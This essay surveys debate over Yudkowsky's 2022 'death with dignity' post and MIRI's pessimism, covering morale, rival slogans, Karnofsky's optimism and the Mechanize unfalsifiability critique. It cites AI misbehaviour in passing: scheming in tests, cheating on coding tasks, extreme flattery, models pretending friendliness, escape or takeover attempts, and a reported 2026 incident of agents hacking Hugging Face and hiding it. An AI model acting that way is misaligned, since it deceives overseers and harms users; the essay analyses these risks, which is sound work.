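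One commenter said they would count that answer as a lie if Yudkowsky thought things were so desperate, and cited his 2021 remarks as a reason to think he did. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive, and that a man who says he is a teapot deceives nobody, least of all on 1 April. The commenter asked what everybody was supposed to know in this case. If someone makes a claim on April Fools' Day and then says that it was a joke and the truth is something else, readers can reasonably take the second statement seriously, because the speaker has claimed to step outside the joke.

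Another reader preferred to call it collusion, like praising a friend's cooking because the friend would rather hear that than the truth. When someone asked whether over 90% of readers had recognised the disclaimer as untrue, one reader answered that it wasn't clear to him.

The teapot defence doesn't fit the purpose Yudkowsky gave for the disclaimer, which was to offer readers a line of retreat. A line of retreat helps only people who believe in it, so the disclaimer could comfort readers only by misleading them. That would be a small deception, but close to the kind he had argued against a page earlier, when he rejected lying to keep people calm.

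Bensinger clarified in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. He said the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views in his usual loose style, which explained phrases such as "0%". Bensinger had complained about the title before the post went up, but told Yudkowsky he would rather see it published with a bad title than not at all. He later also regretted the line about a preview because it sounded too plausible.

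This comment settles what Yudkowsky meant, but it was one of more than 500, so readers of the post could easily have missed it. One reader took so long to work out whether the post expressed Yudkowsky's actual thoughts that they hesitated to call it candid.

Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, suspected that the joke was there to provide deniability for extreme, poorly supported claims. That motive is unlikely, because Yudkowsky had said much the same thing without any joke the previous autumn, and he said it again in June.

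### Whether he spoke for MIRI

Bensinger also went through several possible meanings of the title. He said that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would run the organisation accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved. He also said its researchers did not have to think in terms of dignity or get Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval for their choice of research.

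He did not think the pessimism was very new. In 2014, before Soares ran MIRI, the Financial Times reported him as giving only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him and some important people seemed to understand the problem well. His estimate of success then reached double digits. He lowered it again when the political situation got worse and, separately, when he decided that those people had not understood the problem so well after all. (This is also some support for Yudkowsky's claim that a spirit of cooperation existed before OpenAI, although it comes from a close colleague's memory.)

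To show that MIRI's researchers did not all expect almost certain failure, Bensinger cited a survey he had run about a year earlier. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The five people at MIRI who answered gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

The table converts these answers into bits, the dignity post's unit. The last column shows how much a small fraction of a bit would raise the chance of success from each starting chance, compared with the increase from the same fraction at 50%.

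| Answer | Implied chance of avoiding the loss | Log odds in bits | Steepness compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 34% | −0.96 | 90% |
| 70% (two people) | 30% | −1.22 | 84% |
| 96% | 4% | −4.58 | 15% |
| 98% | 2% | −5.61 | 8% |

Three of the five therefore gave answers far from the flat bottom of the curve, where Yudkowsky placed humanity and thought people needed to reframe their goal. By his reasoning, if those answers were right, it made sense to work hard for survival itself. The question also covered futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had, so the respondents may have thought extinction from this cause less likely than their answers suggest.

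Bensinger used the five answers only to refute a claim about everyone, and a few answers are enough for that. They are too few to establish what MIRI's researchers believed as a group. He also did not know whether the optimists or the pessimists had been less likely to reply, and the survey was a year old, though he doubted that the range of views had changed much.

The comments under the post also showed disagreement inside MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, was more optimistic than Yudkowsky because she thought researchers would probably have a good theory of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, within a decade, and because she thought transformative AI was further away than Yudkowsky did. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member at the time, loved the post but suggested a more accurate headline in the style of a satirical newspaper, in which Yudkowsky announces on MIRI's behalf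 that MIRI has adopted the "death with dignity" strategy.

Gaensbauer thought MIRI owed its supporters an official explanation from Soares and Bourgon of how Yudkowsky's recent writing related to its plans. He pointed out that MIRI relied on communities that needed to understand what it was doing, and that a post announcing a new strategy had not described any change in its work. Bensinger agreed that a strategy post was overdue and hoped to have one before too long. Bourgon published one 21 months after the dignity post.

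The post represented MIRI's most senior people reasonably well but its researchers much less well. Yudkowsky could have avoided most of the trouble by putting his own name in the title instead of MIRI's.

### Missing reasons

Gaensbauer mainly complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extremely high probability of doom without explaining his reasoning or what had changed. Some supporters could not tell whether MIRI had learned something alarming or had run out of ideas.

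Bensinger guessed that the post appeared when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", and because MIRI was less sure what to do and hoped candid conversation would help. He soon gave this second reason for publishing *Six Dimensions* as well. On this account, no single discovery prompted the announcement. Bensinger added that MIRI had published long conversations to explain its background views, and that readers should ask about whatever still seemed to be missing. Gaensbauer had already pointed out that the conversations were so long and complicated that many people had not read them all.

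Bensinger also suspected that people were asking for stricter standards for high estimates of the chance of doom than for low ones. He argued that both are factual claims, and that an ideal reasoner would examine them equally carefully. He worried that a stricter rule for pessimists would make people hide alarming beliefs. Gaensbauer replied that he wanted no such rule. He objected to the missing reasons, and would presumably have wanted them from an optimist too.

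Both men were right, but applying the same standard of evidence to both sides helps Yudkowsky less than it might seem. Someone who starts at even odds needs about two bits of evidence to reach either an 80% or a 20% chance of doom, and almost ten to reach either 99.9% or 0.1%. Anyone who is nearly certain therefore needs more evidence, whichever way they lean. Christiano, who put the risk at about 20%, needed much less evidence to justify his number than Yudkowsky did.

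One reader tried to find out where the pessimism came from by asking for separate estimates of how soon AGI would arrive, whether researchers would find a promising method by then, and whether everyone would use it. The source matters because buying time would help a lot if people had only a few years left, but a short delay would be nearly useless if 5,000 people working for fifteen years would still probably fail. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky was more confident about the problem's difficulty than about when AGI would arrive. He also quoted an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky declined to name years, partly because he feared that any numbers he gave would be "stupider than my intuitions".

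Yudkowsky supplied many of the missing reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin*. One reader had upvoted the dignity post because they had already seen a private draft of the later list, which they would have given several months of their life to read. They considered the public post a much less useful rant and were not sure it did more good than harm. So Yudkowsky had already written a good part of his argument when he published the conclusion without it. He may have thought the draft unready, but readers spent two months unable to check a claim he could have at least partly explained.

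A commenter under *AGI Ruin* praised it as frank and said it explained why the expected course of events looked doomed much more clearly than anything else available. Another complained that the post assumed an AGI would try to kill everyone without arguing the point. (Yudkowsky had relied on readers already knowing the arguments for that.) A third reader had expected a gloomy document, but became more optimistic after reading it and was relieved to find no fundamentally new obstacles. This is a good argument for publishing reasons along with conclusions, because readers who see only a number can't discover that they already have an answer to the reasoning behind it.

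Yudkowsky may also have been unable to give all his reasons. A researcher who had debated him thought that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he would not find them so hard to explain. Someone replied that experts can have correct intuitions before they can put them into words, and that their confidence should depend on whether they are right, not on whether they can persuade others. The researcher accepted that this can happen, but thought that if Yudkowsky was relying on insights he was unwilling to publish, he should tell readers, who could then take it into account. That seems fair to ask of someone whose institute had kept much of its research secret, and he could have done it without revealing anything dangerous.

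A reckoning should also cover the past, and the comments were sometimes more informative about it than the post. Kosoy wrote that MIRI had been very keen on logic and had mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data. Yudkowsky disputed this, saying MIRI had deliberately looked "under some street lights where the light was better" to train people on problems where even a beginner could recognise a wrong answer. Kosoy asked why, if the work had been a training exercise, MIRI had not then moved on to the harder problems. That was the right question, but the post had given readers no reason to ask it, because it described the research only as a serious attempt at the real problems.

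### Whether the insults matter

Some readers did not object to the pessimism but found Yudkowsky's recent posts insulting. One called them "actively insulting to the reader", thought he might not realise how he sounded, and suggested an editor who would simply cut the insults. Yudkowsky was sometimes harsher in the comments, where he began one answer to a question "As a minor token of how much you're missing".

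One commenter trusted Yudkowsky more because of his rudeness. The commenter argued that he so obviously wasn't trying to seem professional or impressive that it was easier to see what he did care about, and said they would have gone to him first for an opinion of their own plans. This argument has some merit, since people often use flattery to mislead. But a person can be blunt and mistaken, or blunt because his audience admires bluntness.

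Another commenter argued that honesty differs from frankness, and that an organisation can choose its public words carefully without lying. Somebody replied that any filter between what people think and what they say limits how honest they can be. The first commenter was closer to the truth, because Yudkowsky could have removed every insult from the List without changing any of its claims about AI.

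The stronger complaint was about the effect on other people's honesty. When Yudkowsky asked why a reader had kept a list of disagreements private, several people told him that he was part of the reason. One wrote that his angry posts would convince most readers that, because they were not Yudkowsky, they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution. Another thought the site had become noticeably more hostile since the dignity post and blamed him at least in part. A third said that anyone who disagreed with a famous user had to meet a much higher standard than someone who agreed, so critics kept more to themselves.

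Comments can make a post seem more widely accepted than it is, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 people read a post and half of them agree with it. If 20 of those who agree comment but only five of the others do, 80% of the comments will be favourable. Newcomers will then think the pessimists have nearly won the argument.

It is unclear how often this happened. One long-time reader thought most people kept quiet for more ordinary reasons, such as feeling they were still learning and had little to add, and believed the site was fairly good at welcoming serious criticism. These comments were responses to Christiano's long list of disagreements, which was certainly popular. Bensinger did see some danger of this kind. Under the dignity post, he asked people to be slower to vote unpopular comments below zero, because doing so might pressure others to write for approval.

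## Readers who took the posts as demoralizing fatalism

Some readers accepted that Yudkowsky was sincere but thought he had in effect told people working on AI risk to give up, or had at least made it harder for them to carry on. Their complaint mixes up fatalism, pessimism and demoralization. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Pessimism is the belief that the outcome will probably be bad, which leaves room for effort to improve the odds. Demoralization is the loss of the will to work, which is an effect on people rather than a belief.

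A surgeon who gives a patient a 5% chance and operates anyway is a pessimist, not a fatalist. Fatalism also doesn't have to be demoralizing. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people can believe their work to prevent doom is futile, do it anyway, and be at peace.

### What Yudkowsky told readers about effort

Yudkowsky rejected fatalism in his first answer in the dignity post, where he called it ridiculous to think that dignity meant accepting certain death. He wrote, "If you fight marginally longer, you die with marginally more dignity". He also defined dignity by log odds of survival, which makes no sense to a fatalist, who thinks no project can improve those odds.

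In the summary at the top of the post, however, he wrote that "survival is unattainable" and that people should therefore shift their efforts to dying with slightly more dignity. Taken literally, that is fatalism about survival, and a reader who stopped there would have missed his denial. He was also inconsistent about whether people could achieve dignity. Early on he called even a dignified death "realistically unattainable", but later he recommended dignity as "something you can actually obtain". The two remarks are compatible, since a little more dignity may be possible when a dignified death is not, but a reader looking for encouragement has to work that out.

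Yudkowsky's own example could also discourage readers, since he had written that he was now trying a little less hard. His reason, that effort matters more when the odds are better, was pessimistic rather than fatalistic, but a reader who had relied on him for years might notice only that he was slowing down. One commenter wrote that his words partly served "a personal therapeutic purpose" and that people who still had energy should understand this and press on.

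### "Tantamount to giving up"

In the leading comment under the post, a user called AI_WAIFU rejected the goal of helping humanity die with dignity: "Fuck. That. Noise." Whatever the odds and the best course of action, AI_WAIFU would not describe the aim that way, because emotionally it was "tantamount to giving up". If people survived after all, AI_WAIFU did not want to look back on having adopted that goal. They also doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for it. To motivate themselves, they needed a plan that led to a "catgirl volcano lair", their joking name for a wonderful future. They proposed to think carefully, make a plan, play some anime soundtracks and get started.

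This dispute is only about psychology. A reader objected that Yudkowsky, unlike AI_WAIFU, had discussed the problem with dozens of people. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that he had read AI_WAIFU's comment as being about motivation, not P(doom). AI_WAIFU made one prediction about other people, that the post would push them towards "ineffective doomerism", but offered no evidence for it.

AI_WAIFU also complained that the post went against the spirit of Yudkowsky's own long novel about a rationalist Harry Potter who refuses to accept defeat. Somebody replied that Harry Potter has magic and is fictional, so his attitude has no bearing on ours. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had designed the character to show how a rational hero should think, so the character's attitude was meant to apply to real people. That seems right, but it shows only that Yudkowsky had changed his advice, and he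 might have had good reason to.

One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout and leaving every claim about the odds unchanged. They expected this version to do more good, asserting that among people with accurate beliefs, those with positive attitudes do better than those with negative ones, but cited no studies. If they were right, Yudkowsky could have avoided much of the damage by choosing a different word, without being any less candid.

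### Playing to your outs

Ladish proposed a replacement slogan taken from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win if she drew it. Trying to limit her losses almost always fails when she is far enough behind. She does better to work out which draws could still save her and play as if one were coming, even if it is unlikely.

Suppose a card player will certainly lose in two turns if she only defends. Four of the forty cards left in her deck could win the game on her next turn, but only if she attacks now to weaken her opponent. If she attacks and draws the wrong card, she loses a turn sooner. She should still attack, because it gives her a one-in-ten chance of winning and defending gives her none.

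Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset. He did not dispute the odds, but he objected that "dying with dignity" focuses on dying, and that a web search for the phrase led first to terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He pictured such a patient as peaceful and no longer fighting. By contrast, a Magic player who knows she will probably lose keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. He found that he could face the grim probabilities and still hope for a glorious future, and that this hope helped him get up in the morning.

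He responded to the concern that his slogan might invite the comfortable assumptions Yudkowsky had warned against. He argued that any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, and that a person can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen. For example, someone could develop ways to check that states are obeying an AI treaty without expecting them to sign one. That differs from assuming they will sign and neglecting everything else.

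The best objection in the comments was that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows everything that could save humanity. One reader wanted anyone using the slogan to first imagine somebody screaming at them that they would never know all their outs. Another pointed out that the next few turns going better than expected is also a possible out, and a desperate play can ruin it. In the example, suppose attacking still wins one game in ten, but defending wins half the time if the opponent's hand is weaker than the player expects. She should then defend if she thinks the chance of a weak hand is more than 20%. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument against staking everything on one lucky assumption.

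Other readers worried about how a crowd would act on the slogan. One imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to a different out and often getting in one another's way. Another noted that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so a few people who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Someone replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

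Yudkowsky's word "dignity" also had a defender there, who argued that when every plan seems to leave no chance of survival, people may still sense that one plan is more dignified than another, and that this sense can guide them. But it helps only if it tracks the odds of survival, and the ordinary sense of dignity often doesn't. As someone pointed out in a later discussion, a dying person may refuse resuscitation to preserve their dignity, although being frozen in the hope of later revival would do more for their log odds of survival.

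In reply to such comments, Ladish wrote that he was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him and somewhat confident that his own slogan helped people like him. He was not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general.

### The mother in the vault

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, published a longer objection that April. Like Ladish, he assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and disputed only how people should respond.

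He first addressed readers who might want to go home and spend their last ten years with family and friends. He thought this would waste any miracle that did occur, because nobody would be left to use it. He also applied instrumental convergence to people, arguing that resources and skills help with almost any goal, so good plans in a probably doomed world look a lot like good plans in a hopeful one. He suggested training many more researchers and offering large prizes for ideas. He also suggested ranking possible miracles by likelihood, working out what each would require, and training researchers accordingly. These suggestions make Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for an unnamed miracle somewhat more concrete.

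Turner also thought Yudkowsky had little to offer prospective researchers. Turner would have told them that the situation was bleak and that each was unlikely to save the world. If they still wanted to help, he would have advised them to master deep learning and practise thinking clearly, so that a later breakthrough would not fail for lack of people able to develop it.

Turner's main argument was about how people search for plans. In one example, your mother is starving inside a locked vault and you don't know how to break in. Someone advises you not to expect to open it, and to look for dignified plans, which would work if the door happened to be badly installed. Turner thought a person who simply tried to get her out would find better plans, including better dignified ones, and could do so while remembering that the door would probably stay shut.

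Turner supported this with an old essay, "Trying to Try", in which Yudkowsky argued that a person who wants only to do their best is too easily satisfied, because almost any plan can pass for the best available. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with their last dollar has, in a sense, done their best to become a millionaire. Only a person who insists on the result will keep looking for something better. Turner thought this earlier advice was healthier, though he said he was not trying to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction.

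*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* makes the same comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion. It concedes that aiming at dignity is like trying to try, but considers this less harmful than false hope. It argues that people who persuade themselves that survival is likely will also start to make bad predictions about AI, because beliefs depend on one another, while people who lower their goal can keep all their beliefs accurate. Turner, however, thought feelings were separate from beliefs, so one can feel strong and determined without believing that the future will be good. If most people can do that, they need neither false hope nor a smaller goal. But he was describing his own mind, and acknowledged that other people might be different.

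### Success without dignity

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy challenged the forecast itself. He considered a future with hardly any dignity, in which the AI safety community stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, and still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He called this "success without dignity" but stressed that he did not want anybody to relax. He argued that extra effort is especially valuable if the outcome could go many ways.

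He divided the problem into two parts. The first was to make AI of roughly human ability safe, which he thought might prove trivial or extremely hard. A system trained mainly to predict human writing may learn the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little more training could be enough to make it act on that idea. If the builders do basic audits, a system no smarter than they are might find deception too difficult to be worthwhile. Companies could also train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, or test their products heavily just to avoid lawsuits.

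The second part was to stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous system. By then, safe systems might greatly outnumber unsafe ones. The safe systems could do alignment research, patch security holes, or persuade governments to act by demonstrating the danger.

Karnofsky discussed three objections. AI might pass human ability before anyone could use the safe systems, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions, or a few hostile systems might cause a catastrophe even when outnumbered. He considered each plausible but less than 50% likely. Even so, three independent risks of 50%, any one of which would be fatal, would leave only a 12.5% chance of escaping them all. That is still above his 10%, and many times what Yudkowsky meant by zero.

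He also gave a general reason for optimism, writing that most successful human ventures, such as the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from up close. A bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria, and careless companies and easily cheated safety rules likewise need not lead to extinction. Yudkowsky would answer that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a mosquito, would search for the holes, so the comparison works only for AI too weak to exploit every mistake.

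One event since then supports each of them a little. Gioino reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and in many cases tried to hide it, so aligning AI agents was not trivial in practice. But the hack did no known lasting damage, and it gave people a public warning they could survive.

Karnofsky mostly disputed Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds. He personally cared little whether people felt doomed, and he expected to enjoy working under either outlook. But he suspected that some people liked to believe that only a miracle and a few brilliant researchers could help, because this belief excused them from unpleasant work such as public relations. He thought people who talk well to regulators or build a good reputation could also improve the odds. If he was right, Yudkowsky's pessimism could do harm even if it made nobody sad, by persuading energetic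 people that ordinary work was pointless.

### Does effort need hope?

Bensinger liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to keep people from losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU was trying to keep them from losing motivation. Because people think differently, he advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader told him the word "dignity" was upsetting. He apologised, and suggested that if other people found the word motivating, somebody could explain how to make a browser replace it with something sillier. That might help readers who disliked only the word, but not those upset by the forecast.

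Yudkowsky's defenders also argued that a goal that depends on hope fails when hope runs out. One commenter compared AI_WAIFU's attitude to that of someone who devotes their life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As evidence mounts that time travel is impossible, they can't bring themselves to give up, so they keep making plans that work only if it is possible. If they lowered their ambitions, they might invent a flying car. This is a reasonable warning about self-deception, but a flying car is worth having for its own sake, and it is less obvious what failing slightly better at preventing extinction is worth if no miracle follows.

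In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, Spencer Greenberg recommended acceptance but distinguished it from resignation. By acceptance he meant ceasing to rebel mentally against reality so that one can act. His example was a patient who is probably dying, accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Ladish had used a terminally ill patient as his image of somebody who had stopped fighting, so different people associate the same words with very different behaviour.

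*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues, for people who find arithmetic motivating, that the expected value of trying to save humanity is enormous even if the attempt will probably fail. It credits the argument to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Suppose the future could hold 10²⁰ people, an invented figure. Raising the chance of survival by one in a billion is then worth 100 billion lives on average, over twelve times the number of people alive today. This is an effective answer to anyone who concludes from a tiny chance that effort is worthless, but it may not motivate a tired researcher who will almost certainly see no result.

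Which slogan is better depends on how many people it drives away and how much it improves the work of those who stay. Suppose that with a hopeful slogan, 100 researchers all keep working, but half waste their time on schemes that rest on a comfortable falsehood, so 50 do useful work. With a grim slogan, some leave, and only a tenth of the rest waste their time. The grim slogan is better if 30 leave, since 63 then do useful work, but worse if 50 leave, since only 45 do. The two are about equal if 44 leave. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the debate had real ones.

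### The evidence on morale

Nobody seems to have measured how motivated AI safety researchers were before and after the posts, or counted how many people entered or left the field because of them. The available evidence is anecdotal and points in both directions.

The dignity post distressed some readers. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and that some guidance on coping would be nice. They guessed that the thought of doom badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers. Another said that seeing the post so strongly upvoted made them feel they were going crazy, because they did not expect it to make them happier or more productive. Ladish had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. He was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. The clearest report of people turning away came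 from the MIT student whose two friends decided against working on AI or alignment.

Others found the post energising, including the readers who decided to try alignment research themselves. One commenter felt more motivated by the thought of dying soon, along with family and friends, and was considering leaving a well-paid job to help. They added that if the chance of success were literally 0%, they would probably go into art. Yudkowsky's loose use of "0%" could therefore have affected whether this reader worked on alignment.

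A climate activist said that members of their group had become too depressed to act, so the group began to treat mental health as a resource to manage. Members asked which activities drained them and which they could keep up for another ten years. The activist reported that burnout fell, and that optimism proved neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that leads to action. If that is also true of AI safety, MIRI could have kept its forecast and done more to help people live with it. But the activist gave no figures, and people who had already burned out and left would not have been there to disagree.

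"A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom" appeared on LessWrong within two weeks of the dignity post, and a collection of mental health resources for people worried about alignment followed. Both were popular, which suggests that many people wanted help, but not that Yudkowsky had caused their distress. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* says that events in April 2022 made many people sharply more pessimistic. In the first week of that month, Google announced PaLM, an unusually large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. People who became gloomy that week may have been reacting to these announcements rather than to the post.

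The guide also describes what such a belief is like years later. Its author had become a parent and could not promise that the child would reach adolescence. The mother wrote to their infant daughter that she hoped they could give her a good childhood, and that they could at least give her a house filled with love. The parents were plainly sad, but they had not given up on life. They might well have felt the same sadness without ever reading Yudkowsky.

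Much of the distress probably went unreported. *Feelings about the end of the world* notes that effective altruists usually discuss extinction in terms of probabilities and plans, partly because nobody wants to sound extreme or crazy. People who quietly changed careers had even less reason to explain themselves on LessWrong. On the other hand, readers who cried are more memorable than readers who were unaffected, so distress may also seem more common than it was.

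The field did not collapse, and by 2026 it had far more public attention than in 2022. That is little evidence in the posts' favour, because ChatGPT appeared eight months after the dignity post and brought in people who may never have heard of MIRI. A better test would have been to ask the same researchers every few months about their hours, their projects and how likely they thought success was. If those who became more pessimistic had then worked less than those who did not, the critics would have had a strong case.

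### Soares's retirement savings

Soares has planned part of his own life around the forecast. Gioino reports that he said on a podcast in October 2026 that he does not save for retirement. He still has a 401(k), an American retirement account, from Google, which he left in 2014 to join MIRI, but he has not paid into it for a decade. (Employees generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so the fact that he isn't saving elsewhere is stronger evidence.) If his dates are right, he stopped contributing years before the 2022 posts.

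His stated odds, of more than 50% that humanity has less than ten years left, do not quite explain his decision to save nothing. A 60% chance would remove 60% of the expected value of his savings, which is a reason to save less, but not to stop saving. He may expect the odds to get worse after those ten years, or think the money does more good now. If he is wrong, he will bear the loss himself. But a reader who copies him without sharing his reasons could end up poor in old age, which would be a more tangible harm than low spirits.

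But Soares is not a fatalist. He said "I don't think it's inevitable" and that he does everything he can to prevent it. He compared his confidence in the outcome to knowing that he would lose a chess game to grandmaster Magnus Carlsen without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. But he could avoid losing by not playing, and MIRI now similarly campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence. Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

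He also mentioned C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, it would find people doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, not cowering. Soares wanted it to find people lobbying their governments for treaties.

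## Readers who called the posts unfalsifiable

Most of what MIRI's leaders wrote in 2022 had no dates, and some readers concluded that no evidence could ever prove it wrong. Soares's forecast that humanity probably has less than ten years left does have a date. Nobody would survive to confirm it, but if people are still around in October 2036, that will be only mild evidence against it, because he said an early end was likely, not certain.

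Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast is falsifiable, because a possible observation would count against it. If somebody builds a machine far more capable than people by roughly today's methods, and people are still alive and in charge twenty years later, he was wrong. But nobody can run this test safely, because the people running it would die if the forecast were right.

A claim may have good support even if people can't test it for a long time. A doctor who warns a young smoker that cigarettes will probably kill him by seventy can't prove it this year, but she has the records of millions of other smokers. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, a calculation anyone could repeat. There are no records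 of other planets that built superintelligence, so an estimate of P(doom) must rely on arguments and on what people learn from weaker machines.

Yudkowsky argued in the List that good behaviour in weak systems tells us little about strong ones. That rules out most of the evidence readers could use before strong systems exist, and he said little about what they should watch instead. This is a flaw in how he argued more than in the claim itself, and he could fix it by naming results that would make him more hopeful. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a claim isn't false just because it is hard to check, but thought people should be suspicious when somebody makes such a claim with great confidence, as Yudkowsky did.

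### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on 25 November. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and began by saying that their critics think its work will destroy the world, so they had a stake in the answer. They were attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book, not the 2022 posts, but the core argument is the same.

They agreed it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they wanted a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, and called one that covers only future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

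In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares had offered as evidence six kinds of trouble with existing systems, including scheming in tests, cheating on programming tasks, antisemitic outbursts and extreme flattery. They wrote that these cases looked just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answered that all six were familiar human vices and that most chatbots rarely behave this way.

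The list is weak evidence for either side, because a system trained on human writing would probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever the cause. The possibility that a future superintelligence might have only human faults is also not very comforting, although the critics had a reply, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour making some humans much smarter.

The critics' best passage is about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous or she may be planning to poison everyone, and arguably most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without a specific sign of murderous intent. Barnett and colleagues thought the same of the suggestion that friendly chatbots are only pretending. They are right that "it might be pretending" is not evidence that it is. But people trust the coworker because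 they have eaten many harmless cookies and know roughly how people think from their own case, and they have much less of either kind of knowledge about AI.

They also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining everything afterwards. According to the essay, the two men had not foreseen language models or predicted that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet they then insisted that their theory had always been compatible with both. This accusation is only partly fair. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, had already described how an AI might behave better and better until it was strong enough to stop cooperating, and the List came out almost six months before ChatGPT. So MIRI did not invent the claim that weak systems would behave well to explain away ChatGPT's good behavior, though hardly anyone would have guessed from MIRI's writing how well ChatGPT would behave.

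The essay has an inconsistency of its own. It says Y&S's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory does predict such plots, it has failed a test, so it can't also be untestable. The essay's authors could reply that the theory fails on its natural reading and that its defenders then switch to a reading that no evidence could refute. That would be a complaint about how the defenders argue, and the authors would have to show it case by case.

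*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply by S.K., argues that AIs are unlikely to bother trying to escape or take over the world unless they know that they can, so the lack of attempts may show only a lack of opportunity. S.K. conceded that Yudkowsky's love of metaphors was an unfortunate quirk that made his arguments look worse than they were. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues complained about the insistence that only empirical evidence counts. That complaint is reasonable, since people rightly act on theoretical arguments all the time, but such arguments seldom justify near-certainty by themselves.

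Another LessWrong commenter argued that MIRI had done well against people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, but that hardly any of its predictions distinguished its view from that of an optimist who also expected AGI soon. The commenter compared this to a dispute about a dog in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog have done better than those who expected the fire to go out, but they have not yet made a prediction that could count against someone who expects the fire to burn hotter and the dog to live. The commenter added that the optimist had made no prediction that could count against MIRI either. If so, both should be less confident, Yudkowsky by much more.

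### Predicting the end and not the path

MIRI usually replies that one can know where a process will end without knowing how it gets there. Soares illustrated this with the example of losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

The logic is sound, but the comparison helps the critics in two ways. People are confident in Carlsen because he has played thousands of recorded games, and there is no such record for a superintelligence. Spectators can also learn from the game before it ends. If Carlsen gives away his queen for nothing on move ten, they should be less confident that he will win, even if they never claimed to know what move he would make.

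Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in the book that language models are noisy evidence, because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 90% sure of the danger theory, which is that current methods produce AI that will turn on people once it is strong enough. A new model then goes a year without serious misbehaviour. The chance of this was 90% if the danger theory is true, since a weak system does best by behaving, and 99% if such systems are basically safe. The odds in favour of danger fall from 9 to 1 to about 8.2 to 1, which leaves the person 89% sure, so MIRI is right that such a year should change little.

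If the model does misbehave seriously, the person should become nearly 99% sure of the danger theory, because misbehaviour had a 10% chance under that theory and 1% under its rival, which raises the odds tenfold, to 90 to 1. Bad behaviour can legitimately be much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but good behaviour must then be some evidence against the danger theory. If both theories made good behaviour equally likely, they would also make misbehaviour equally likely, and the appendix's six kinds of trouble would not support either one. Ten years of good behaviour would lower the person's confidence from 90% to about 78%, on the generous assumption that each year is independent evidence.

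Some observations would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. For example, a system might have a real opportunity to escape, believe that nobody was watching, and still not try. If that outcome has a 20% chance under the danger theory and a 90% chance under the rival theory, a single clear case would lower the person's confidence in the danger theory from 90% to 67%. Other good tests would be whether a system still behaved well after a large jump in ability, or whether a tool repeatedly found hidden motives in networks when its users did not know what to look for. None of these tests requires a superintelligence. Yudkowsky could have listed them in 2022 and said how much each result would change his estimate.

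### The olympiad wager

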